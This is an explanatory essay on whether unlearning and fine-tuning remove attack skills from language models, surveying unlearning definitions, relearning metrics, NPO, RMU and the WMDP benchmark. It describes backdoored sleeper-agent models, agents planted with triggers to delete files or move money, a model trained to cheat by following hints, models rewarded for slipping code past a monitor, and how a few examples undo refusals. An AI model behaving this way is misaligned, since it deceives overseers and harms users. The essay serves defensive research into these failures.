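# Whether unlearning or fine-tuning removes attack capabilities acquired by AI models

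## What would it mean to remove an attack skill from a model?

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained AI model behave as if it had never learned chosen parts of what it knows. The idea began with privacy. Cao and Yang named it in 2015, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, and most of the early work served the "right to be forgotten" in European data-protection law. When a person withdraws their data, the company has to remove that data's influence from its model. Researchers have since applied the same methods to knowledge and skills that would make a language model useful to someone planning harm, including attacks on computer systems.

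A model that writes code well has usually learned a good deal about how code fails. A developer may also deliberately train a copy of its model to attack, for instance to test its own defences, which leaves that copy with a skill the developer doesn't want in a product. The developer can try to train the skill out, or discard that copy and go back to an earlier saved one. Which is better depends partly on what "removed" means, and people use the word for different states of a model.

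### How the skill gets in

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers, and whatever the model has learned is spread across them rather than stored in a separate file of facts that someone could open and edit. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training.

Models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from an enormous body of text and code. Mid-training continues this with a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture, often heavy on code and mathematics. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. Among other things, it turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights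 to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers mix and repeat the later stages.

Suppose a model can read the source code of an unfamiliar program, find a place where the program uses a number from an outside user without checking it, and write an input that exploits the mistake to take over the machine. It could have learned this from general pretraining data, without anyone deciding to teach it to attack, because that data includes security textbooks, published reports of old flaws, programmers' explanations of their patches, and a vast amount of ordinary code. A developer could also have trained it on attack tasks by giving it practice targets and rewarding break-ins. More narrowly, a developer could have trained it against one particular defence, such as a monitor that scans for malicious code, and rewarded whatever got past. Such a model learns, among other things,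 what that monitor fails to detect, which it would be unlikely to learn from general data. An attack-trained model is one that has been trained in either of these two deliberate ways.

How a model acquired a skill probably affects how easily the skill can be removed. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) were more successful at removing invented birthdays that they had fine-tuned into a model than facts it had learned in pretraining, but they tried only one dataset of fine-tuned information and tested no attack skills.

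### Able and willing, facts and skills

Attack capability is what a model can do towards an attack when it tries, whether or not it would agree to help. Refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests, changes what the model agrees to do. The model in the example might refuse to break into a program, then do most of the same work when asked to review the code for bugs. Deeb and Roger similarly criticize the usual tests of unlearning, because grading a model's answers to questions measures its propensity to use what it knows and misses knowledge it has but doesn't show.

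Knowing a fact, such as that a certain version of a library mishandles image files, is also different from having a skill, such as spotting the same sort of mistake in a library that nobody has examined yet.

Deeb and Roger define removal for facts. Suppose the World Health Organization dates from 1948 in one world and 1949 in another, and a model is trained in each. If unlearning has worked, the resulting weights are the same in both worlds, apart from the randomness of training, and nobody could tell from them which year was the true one. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, Y the right answer, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The definition applies only to questions that nobody could realistically guess from general knowledge.

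It is hard to see what the counterfactual Y would be for a skill. There is no counterfactual world in which a program can safely trust numbers from a stranger, and a model that had lost every lesson on exploitation could still work out some techniques from what it knows about programs and memory. Deeb and Roger exclude skills from their test because it needs facts that can't be learned from one another, and practice on some coding problems helps with the rest. They also filtered WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, partly to remove questions that tested skills. Evidence that a method does or doesn't remove facts therefore applies to attack skills only by analogy.

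### Refusal, suppression and removal

If the example model no longer produces working exploits after the developer has treated it, one possibility is that it still can but refuses. A cleverly phrased request may then be enough to get it to produce one.

Another is suppression. The model makes the attempt but gives wrong or garbled answers, because the treatment has blocked the skill from its output without removing it from the weights. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) uses the term in nearly this sense, for blocking an output while the underlying influence may still be recoverable.

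Removal, in the strong sense, means that the model's weights hold no more of the attack skill than those of a model that was never taught it. Anyone who wants the skill back has to teach it from scratch, as they would with a model that never had it.

A model whose skill has been suppressed and one whose skill is gone can score equally badly on a test. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found that unlearning in image classifiers lowered accuracy on the forget set (the examples whose effect the developer wants gone) to around 50%. Fine-tuning only on the retain set (the examples on which performance must hold up) brought forget-set accuracy back to nearly 100%, without showing the models any of the forgotten examples again.

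*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) sorts the methods called unlearning by their aims. Some make particular outputs less likely. Others scramble the model's internal representations so that it becomes confused about a topic, replace one association with another, or train the model to say that it doesn't know. Still others are filters outside the model, which leave its weights unchanged. Any of these methods may work well for its purpose, but according to the paper, none by itself removes what the model learned from its training data.

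A model that has stopped helping attackers may still have the skill, and whether that matters seems to depend on who can change its weights. Users of a model on a company's own servers see only its outputs, and Yoon and colleagues accept that not answering is "often sufficient" where the aim is only to control what users see. Deeb and Roger likewise allow that safety may require only making information hard to reach, though they add that people tend to overestimate how hard they have made it. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker can fine-tune it. Developers who plan to keep training a model should worry too, since the classifiers regained their accuracy through training unrelated to the forgotten examples.

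### The model that was never taught

Researchers usually judge removal by comparing the treated model with a second model trained in the same way on the same data, but without the forget set. Unlearning is exact if the treated model and the retrained one follow the same probability distribution. Exact unlearning is defined in terms of distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data end with different weights.

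Hardly anyone can achieve this for a large model, so researchers settle for an approximate match. One common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a result gives away about any single record. It requires, for every set S of possible models,

P[treated model in S] ≤ e^ε · P[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same again with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero the distributions are identical, and larger values allow a looser match.

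If the retrained model can answer a question thanks to other data, a properly treated model should be able to answer it too. A treated model that does much worse than the retrained one has lost too much. Yoon and colleagues point out that a blanket refusal has this effect, yet scores very well on tests that reward failure. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small chess models only on games in which no check occurs, and these models still ranked the legal replies to a check nearly as well as fully trained ones. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of code but no attack tutorials would presumably still learn something about attacks.

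The two position papers from 2026 both propose clearer definitions of "unlearning", but the definitions differ. Yoon and colleagues reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining". They use "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, starting from some examples of it, so that the treated model matches one that never saw any instance of that behaviour. In their example, a model has learned to recognise shapes, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the circles right because plenty of other circles remain in its data, but it gets the forgotten star wrong because there were few stars to begin with. After perfect unlearning, it fails on every circle and every star.

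| The aim | Yoon and colleagues | Triantafillou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Match a model retrained without these particular examples | machine unlearning | untraining |
| Match a model retrained without any example of the behaviour | machine unlearning only if someone can specify all the examples | unlearning |
| Stop the model from producing certain answers | suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal, depending on the aim | no term; the paper leaves deletion against suppression aside |

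This distinction matters for attack skills. Suppose the pretraining data held 50,000 write-ups of software flaws and the developer puts 500 of them in the forget set. Untraining could succeed perfectly and change almost nothing, because a model trained on only the other 49,500 would be about as good at exploiting flaws. A developer who wants the skill gone needs what the second row of the table describes. Because the procedure can be carried out without achieving that result, it is less confusing to use "unlearning" for the procedure and "removal" for the result. Unlearning is then any change to a trained model's weights meant to make it behave as if it lacked the knowledge or skill.

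Yoon and colleagues make a point about testing that is useful even if one rejects their terminology. They imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning that its developer had no right to use. After treatment, the model fails on the original problems. If it still solves new problems better than it would have without that training, the influence remains as what they call a derived capability. The corresponding test for the example model would use flaws in programs that appear nowhere in the forget set.

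All this assumes that someone can identify the data that taught the skill. Xu and colleagues observe that a capability may come from records nobody can identify. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours for which leaving out a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful reference, and they say edge detection in images may have no such part. Finding software flaws seems to be a mixed case, because models learn it partly from attack write-ups and partly from ordinary debugging. A model retrained without either could hardly program.

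Retraining a large model for comparison is also extremely expensive. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes if researchers disclose them, such as a smaller retraining study or the strongest checkpoint from before the model was trained on the data in question. For a copy trained to attack, the developer may already have that checkpoint, as the master copy from which it makes new working copies. If a model acquired the skill gradually during pretraining, there is no clear point before the skill from which to take a checkpoint.

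### Two measures

The next two measures come from a relearning test, in which a tester briefly fine-tunes the treated model and checks how quickly the lost skill returns.

The recovered share is the part of the lost score that comes back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 60% on four-choice questions about attacks. Unlearning brings it down to 27%, and since blind guessing would give 25%, that looks like ignorance. After a short bout of fine-tuning it scores 57%. It had lost 33 points and regained 30 of them:

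(57 − 27) / (60 − 27) = 30/33 ≈ 0.91.

Deeb and Roger's Recovery Rate divides the treated model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model stayed at 60% after retraining, the invented model would have a Recovery Rate of 57/60, or 95%. If the invented model had regained nothing, its rate would still be 27/60, or 45%. The 88% for which their paper is known is this kind of ratio, not the share of lost points regained.

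A high recovered share counts against an unlearning method only if the fine-tuning didn't teach the answers afresh. Deeb and Roger deal with this by retraining on some facts and testing on others that are independent of them. That approach mostly doesn't work for skills, so the tester also needs to give the same fine-tuning to a control, the model that was never taught the skill. If the control also climbs from 27% to 57%, the tester can't tell from the treated model's 30-point gain whether any of the skill was left in it. If the control reaches only 30%, then 27 of the treated model's 30 points probably came from something already in its weights. (These numbers are invented too.) *UNO* (2025), a paper on image generators, makes this kind of comparison and found different results on different data. On handwritten digits, the treated models produced less of the forgotten class after retraining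 than the control did, but on photographs of faces, every treated model regained more than the control. These were single runs, so they don't establish much about the methods, but they show why the control is needed.

The relearning ratio divides the amount of training the treated model needs to regain the skill by the amount a never-taught model needs to reach the same level. In a hypothetical case where the treated model needs 100 training steps and the never-taught model needs 2,000, the ratio is 0.05, and much of the skill must have remained in the weights. A ratio near 1 would indicate that the skill had been removed.

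*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) introduced this ratio for image classifiers and called it the Anamnesis Index. The paper counts the steps a model takes to come within a set margin of the original accuracy. It suggests a margin of 5 to 10%, because some treated models regained most of their accuracy almost at once but took very long to regain the rest. The ratio's denominator answers Deeb and Roger's objection to plain relearning time, which is that a tester who sees the skill return after 100 steps can't tell whether 100 is few or many.

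It doesn't answer their other objection. Some methods are designed to make fine-tuning slow, so a model treated this way could need its 2,000 steps even though it still has the skill. Chundawat and colleagues are also wary of ratios far above 1, which may mean that the treatment has changed the weights so much that anyone could detect it. The ratio can also mislead when its denominator, the retrained model's relearning time, is very small. In a few of their experiments it exceeded 200 only because the retrained model had relearned the forgotten class in a single pass through the data.

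Language models have a version of that last problem. Marosi and Antal found that chess models never taught a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had once had it and lost it. That is a ratio of 0.05 to 0.2, so the invented example is plausible. But the never-taught models also learned quickly. Late in their general training, they picked up the missing skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a blank model of the same size needed, or 3.1 to 7.5% if one counts the warm-up steps before training on the skill began. The better the model was at everything else, the fewer tokens it needed. A fair ratio therefore requires a never-taught model that is as far along in its general training as the treated one, because almost any treatment would look like a failure when compared against a blank model. Even a treated model with a perfect ratio of 1 could still learn the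 attack skill from few tokens if it is already a good enough programmer.

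## Does further fine-tuning remove an attack skill?

A developer that has trained a copy of its model to attack will probably first try to remove the skill with more fine-tuning, because it is cheap and the developer already does a lot of it. The developer could teach the copy to refuse attack requests, train it on ordinary work and hope that the unused skill fades, or penalise the unwanted behaviour directly. All of these methods change the weights only as much as is needed to fit the new examples, and a model can usually fit them without losing the old skill.

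### Refusal training

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights to make it likely to answer requests it should decline with polite refusals. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that standard safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, and *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from that finding. A coding model with this training would be unlikely to begin writing an exploit, but if something got it past the opening words, it would probably continue much as it would have before the training.

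Light fine-tuning can undo safety training. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, replicated a result of this kind with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta. At first the model complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test, but after fine-tuning on a handful of examples, it complied with all of them. They then fine-tuned it on ten refusals, and it went back to declining about 99% of the time. Safety training typically uses over 100,000 examples, so ten can hardly have taught the model to refuse from scratch. It had evidently kept both the ability to refuse and the ability to comply throughout.

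That test counts how often the model complies but doesn't grade whether the answers would help an attacker. It is easier to see what fine-tuning does to an ability when researchers know exactly what abilities the model has. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built such models for *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar. In one version, 99.9% of the training was on the letter *a* and 0.1% on *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count only *b*, in some runs on strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. In those runs, the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*'s and adding one. Its accuracy at reporting the number of *a*'s collapsed, and anyone testing it at that point would have concluded that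 one skill had replaced the other.

But the model still computed the number of *a*'s. When Jain and colleagues switched off just 5 to 15 neurons, the model output that number again, while its accuracy on the new task fell. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the numbers in a model's intermediate layers as input, could also often recover the count. Jain and colleagues call what fine-tuning added a "wrapper", a small extra step that changes the output of an old ability but leaves the ability in place.

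They also trained the models back towards the old task and compared them with a model that had only ever learned to count *b*. When pretraining had included plenty of practice on both letters, the old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 iterations. In the 99.9% version it took about 3,000, against 4,500 for the comparison model. This relearning ratio of roughly 0.67 is much weaker evidence of a surviving skill than the pruning result, although the comparison model also needed larger weight changes at each step to learn the task at all. Fine-tuning the 99.9% version with larger steps did more damage, and the probe then read the old count less accurately. So fine-tuning can degrade an ability, at least in a model this small, but the gentler kind that developers commonly use mostly hides it.

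### Does an unused skill fade?

Neural networks can lose old skills when they train on new material. Researchers have studied this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. It is normally a problem, but a developer with an attack-trained copy of a model might hope to use it by training the copy on harmless tasks until the attack skill is gone.

A collapse in test scores may be temporary. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. Much as Deeb and Roger did, they then briefly fine-tuned checkpoints from the new training on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on that other half returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints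 from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final checkpoint. They call this "spurious forgetting", in which the model stops applying its knowledge to the old task but keeps most of that knowledge.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer a mechanism in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. In their simplified memory, each fact has a key, which is a list of numbers standing for the subject of the fact:

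k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

Here μ is the same for every fact, e_i belongs to fact i alone, and α sets how much the keys have in common. When the model trains on new facts, its internal representation h_a of an old fact a moves at a rate of roughly

dh_a/dt = −α · δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on a, so all the old facts move together in the same direction. That is enough to produce wrong answers, but the differences between the facts, which hold the actual information, barely change. Once the model has learned the new facts, further training reverses much of the shift. The approximation leaves out smaller changes that are specific to each fact, and these build up and slowly erase the old facts for good.

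Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, on new facts and measured its recall of facts it already knew. When the new facts gave invented people random employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then eroded. When the new facts concerned real products and their makers, recall never recovered without intervention. Even then, removing one direction of change from each weight update restored most of the old facts, so the common shift accounted for most of the apparent steady erasure.

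Further training can overwrite what a model has learned. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that models trained close to the limit of what they can store cannot absorb new information without losing some of the old. Models with spare capacity forgot almost nothing when they also trained on text they had generated themselves. It is unclear how close large commercial models are to their storage limit. Even if a developer deliberately filled a model to that limit, they would have little control over what it forgot.

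Forgetting seems fairly mild under the training that companies actually use. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after nearly 30 real cases of further training, counting the questions that a model got right before and wrong afterwards, minus the number expected from guessing. Losses were mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to lose less. Some of these losses probably didn't reflect lost knowledge. For example, a model specialised for code might answer a question about American presidents and then continue into a block of code, which made its answer hard to extract.

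How much a model forgets also depends on the type of training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) that reaches similar performance on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original model's, and reinforcement learning tends to keep them close. A developer that trains its attack-trained copy further on ordinary tasks should therefore expect less of the attack skill to fade with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning.

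Further training on harmless data can also remove good behaviour and restore a weakened ability, which is roughly the opposite of what a developer trying to remove an attack skill would want. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tested two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to misbehave less in scenarios involving murder and data theft. That training had also lowered the models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on generic instructions paired with the model's own answers. At the worst point, one version had lost 88% of the improvement in its behaviour, while its science scores recovered. The other, which had first been trained on documents about the principles behind the behaviour, lost only 39%. These results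 come from single runs.

An attack-trained copy also acquired its skill late, so the skill might fade as that behaviour did. This would fit Deeb and Roger's greater success at removing information that they had fine-tuned into a model, but none of these experiments followed an attack skill through later training. Much probably depends on whether the later training uses the skill. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning strengthened an old ability where it was useful for the new task. Ordinary programming includes a lot of debugging, which is also practice for finding exploitable flaws. Skill at evading one particular monitor has no such everyday use, so it seems more likely to fade.

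### Training against the behaviour itself

A developer can also fine-tune a model to remove a specific skill. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small language models that write children's stories to stop using plot twists. One method cut the share of stories with a twist, as judged by a classifier, to 12%. A control model pretrained without any twists also scored 12%, so someone testing only the outputs would have concluded that the skill was gone. Jain and colleagues then trained both models to write twists.

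| Training iterations on twists | Model trained to avoid twists | Model never taught twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The treated model had a clear head start, and the never-taught model needed far more practice to catch up.

Most later studies of direct training concern behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do, more than ability. The best known is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to behave harmfully, for instance by inserting vulnerable code, when a trigger appeared, and then gave them safety training. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), such behaviours can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training,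 which involves searching for inputs that set off the bad behaviour and training on them, may have taught the models to recognise their trigger more reliably.

*Sleeper Agents* tested whether a model's habit of writing vulnerable code on cue survived safety training. Any competent coding model can write such code, so the paper doesn't quite show that safety training can't remove dangerous capabilities, though people sometimes cite it as proof of this. It is relevant to an attack-trained copy because the copy may have acquired a habit along with its skill. A model rewarded for slipping code past a monitor might go on doing so in situations that its later safety training never covers.

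Further fine-tuning can remove a planted attack behaviour, even when the defender doesn't know what triggers it. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to respond to certain triggers by deleting files, transferring money or taking other harmful actions while using software tools. They then tested a defence that plants a second trigger and afterwards trains the model to behave normally when it appears. Planting the second trigger alone erased the original behaviour in about 56% of 115 experiments. In others, the original behaviour survived fully or partly, or the old trigger now set off the new action. Training against the second trigger then removed nearly all the remaining attack behaviours. In one variant, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs.

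The ability itself was never at risk in these experiments, since an assistant that couldn't delete a file or make a payment would be of little use. Even after the habit had disappeared from one treated model's behavior, Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in its intermediate layers.

He and colleagues compared several ways of training against a behaviour and tested how long the results lasted. They taught GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. It did so on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. They then trained it to ignore the hints, using supervised examples, reinforcement learning, or PEARL, their own variant of reinforcement learning. PEARL cuts cheating answers off at random points, makes the model continue from there and rewards it for recovering,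 so that the training reaches beyond the first few tokens. They then trained the resulting models further, either on unrelated reasoning problems or on examples of cheating.

| Method | Cheating after treatment | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

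Before it was taught to cheat, the model followed the hints 26.1% of the time, and all three methods pushed it well below that rate. This suggests that the treatment did more than remove the cheating and added a new habit of ignoring hints. The habit also gave some protection against further training. The original model had gone from 26.1% to 70.3% after training on 2,000 examples, most of them with hints, while the treated models ended up between 22% and 36% after the second round. If the two rounds of training were otherwise alike, the treated models learned to cheat more slowly than a model that had never been taught to.

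This probably does not carry over to an attack skill. The alternative to following a hint is solving the problem, and a developer can easily supply thousands of examples of that. Knowing how to exploit a memory error has no comparable alternative, so the developer can only reward the model for failing or declining, and a model can learn to do either while keeping the skill.

He and colleagues also worked with a version fine-tuned on insecure code, which had begun to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medication to a bored user. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety examples cut the rate of such answers from 29.5% to 3.83%, but the rate rose to 14.82% after 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With PEARL, it stayed below 2%. These figures measure the model's answers to open-ended questions, not whether it had become worse at writing insecure code.

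### Checking whether a copy was attack-trained

Because fine-tuning changes so little, it can leave evidence of what it was for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models made by fine-tuning seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on narrow material. The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They then subtracted one model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading, from the other's over the first five tokens and averaged the differences.

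This average difference contained information about the fine-tuning, even though the text had nothing to do with it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". Adding it to the model's activations while the model was writing made the output resemble the fine-tuning data. The researchers also gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better on specific details.

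A developer could use this to check a copy whose history it has lost or doesn't trust, as long as it has the master copy for comparison. If the check found a trace of exploit code or of one monitor's rules, the developer would have good reason to discard the copy.

Finding no trace would be much weaker evidence. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to very uniform data, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them. The 33 models had learned false facts, bad advice, a fondness for cats or a secret word, and none had learned to attack anything. Reinforcement learning on a wide range of attack tasks, with other work mixed in, might leave a much fainter trace. A trace also indicates what the training was about, and a copy could in principle keep the trace after losing the skill, or keep the skill after losing the trace.

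Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes other tools for the same job: models trained to answer questions about their own activations (December 2025), an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning (April 2026), and AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing such methods (March 2026). These too were designed mainly to uncover behaviours. If a developer keeps good records of its training runs, those are a simpler and more reliable guide.

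### When fine-tuning is enough

Fine-tuning can still be useful. If the problem is an unwanted behavior and the model needs the underlying ability anyway, as with the agents that deleted files, the developer only wants to change that behavior. Suppression can also be enough when outsiders reach the model only through the developer's own service, where the developer can screen requests and answers, close accounts and correct the model when someone finds a way past its refusals.

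Companies already offer models that are very capable at cyberattacks, and they rely on safeguards to limit access to that skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government bodies that test AI models, compared American closed models with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release with open weights. The evaluators had the safeguards around the closed models switched off so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. The strongest of them took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 exploit tasks on average. The public versions still have this skill but run with the safeguards on.

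Kimi K3 was considerably weaker and did not take full control in any of the 41 tasks. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and Moonshot can't add a monitor to other people's copies once the weights are public. Refusal training is therefore a poor substitute for removing attack skills from an open-weight model.

Even with a closed service, the weights mustn't leak, and a provider that lets customers fine-tune the model has to check both the training data and the resulting model's behaviour, since a handful of examples can be enough to undo refusals. The provider's own updates carry a similar risk. De la Fuente and Conmy's models lost a lot of good behaviour during harmless training, so it would be sensible to test the refusals again after every further round of training, including rounds unrelated to security.

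## How does unlearning work, and how well does it score?

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model new examples to follow and mostly leaves the old skill in place. Unlearning methods target the old material directly. The developer collects a forget set, such as a thousand documents about breaking into software, and a retain set of ordinary text. Training then minimises

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ),

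where θ is the model's weights. L_forget falls as the forgetting proceeds, L_retain rises as the model drifts from its old behaviour on the retain set, and λ sets how much weight the second gets against the first. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, fit twelve recent methods into this form. (The study first came out in October 2025 and is due at a conference in February 2027.) The methods differ mainly in what they use for L_forget.

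### Gradient ascent and NPO

Training normally lowers a model's prediction loss, −log π_θ(y|x). Here x is a stretch of text, y is the text that follows it, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to y after reading x. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set, so it minimises

L_GA(θ) = average over the forget set of log π_θ(y|x).

If the forget set describes how some exploit works, each step of gradient ascent makes the model less likely to continue the description correctly. Raising the loss on this text is meant to roughly undo the earlier training that lowered it.

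The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can always reduce L_GA further by making the model even less likely to produce sentences it has already forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that an example keeps changing a simple classifier's weights by about the same amount after the classifier has stopped predicting it. As a language model's weights keep changing, it soon loses its ability to produce ordinary language too, which they call catastrophic collapse. In one of their tests, forgetting was best after six training steps and then deteriorated drastically. A developer could stop early, but the best time to stop varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

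Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), puts a floor under the loss:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β), with r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

π_ref is the probability that the original model gave to the same text, and β is a positive number chosen by the developer. As the treated model's probability falls towards zero, so do r and the loss, which can't go any lower. The push from each example equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

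w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r = 1 and w = 1, so NPO and gradient ascent begin identically. With β = 1, the push falls to 18% of its original strength when the probability has dropped to a tenth of its starting value, and to 2% when it has dropped to a hundredth. With a smaller β the push weakens less, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

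They tested NPO on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chat model on all the authors, then tried to make it forget some. When the model had to forget 10% of them, only NPO with a retain term left it both useful and hard to distinguish, by a statistical test, from a model that had never seen those authors. The retain term even improved the forgetting, up to a point, perhaps because it helped the model keep writing normal sentences with the wrong facts in them. But facts fine-tuned into a model shortly beforehand are probably easier to remove, as Deeb and Roger's results suggest, and invented biographies have little in common with hacking.

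### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) doesn't use the model's outputs at all. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it to disturb the model's activations instead. Its two terms are

L_forget = average over forget tokens t of ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens t of ‖h_θ(t) − h_ref(t)‖².

h_θ(t) is the list of activations that the treated model computes for token t at one chosen layer, and h_ref(t) is the same list from a frozen copy of the original model. The direction u is random, has length 1 and stays fixed throughout, c sets how far along it the target lies, and ‖·‖² is squared distance. On forget text, then, training drives the activations towards one arbitrary point, and on retain text it holds them where they were.

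An update is easier to follow in an invented layer with two activations per token than in a real one with thousands. Suppose the layer computes h = Wx, where x is a pair of numbers representing the token and W is a 2 × 2 grid of weights that at first leaves x unchanged. Let u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). The forget set contains the token "shellcode", an attacker's term for code injected into a program, with x = (1, 0).

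- Before the update its activation is also (1, 0), and its squared distance from the target is 5² + 8² = 89.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is 2(h − c·u) = (−10, −16).
- A step of size 0.1 against the gradient changes the weights so that the activation moves by (1, 1.6), to (2, 1.6). The squared distance drops to about 57.

The retain term contributes nothing to this first step because the treated and original models are still identical.

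However, the step changed W, which the layer uses for every token. Any other token's activation moves by (1, 1.6) multiplied by the overlap (dot product) between its x and that of "shellcode". "Pastry", at (0, 1), has no overlap and does not move. "Pointer", an everyday programming term for a value that holds a memory address, is at (0.8, 0.6). Its overlap is 0.8, so it moves to (1.6, 1.88), an unintended change.

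The next step pulls "pointer" back only if it is in the retain set. In that case, with λ = 5, it returns to about (1.44, 1.62), still some way from where it began. The retain term also slows the forgetting of "shellcode", which moves only to (2.16, 1.86) instead of the (2.8, 2.88) it would have reached without that term.

In a real model, the later layers can't process the distorted activations well. Li and colleagues' first version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice, but they found that its effect came from making the activations larger and hardly depended on the direction, so a random direction would work. RMU changes only three layers. Li and colleagues concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and fine-tuning on the forget set restored the lost scores in their own test.

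### The WMDP benchmark

Most claims about unlearning hazardous knowledge rely on a benchmark that Li and colleagues published alongside RMU in March 2024. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. It cost over $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions after working out what an attacker would need to know, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

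The cyber questions follow the stages of an attack. Over 1,200 cover finding weaknesses and preparing exploits, for instance by reading source code, machine instructions or captured network traffic. Li and colleagues concentrated on this stage because it is often the hardest, and because less skilled people can use an exploit once somebody has packaged it. Another 272 questions cover exploitation, including common attack tools; 182 cover what attackers do after getting in; 20 cover scouting a target; and the rest test background knowledge.

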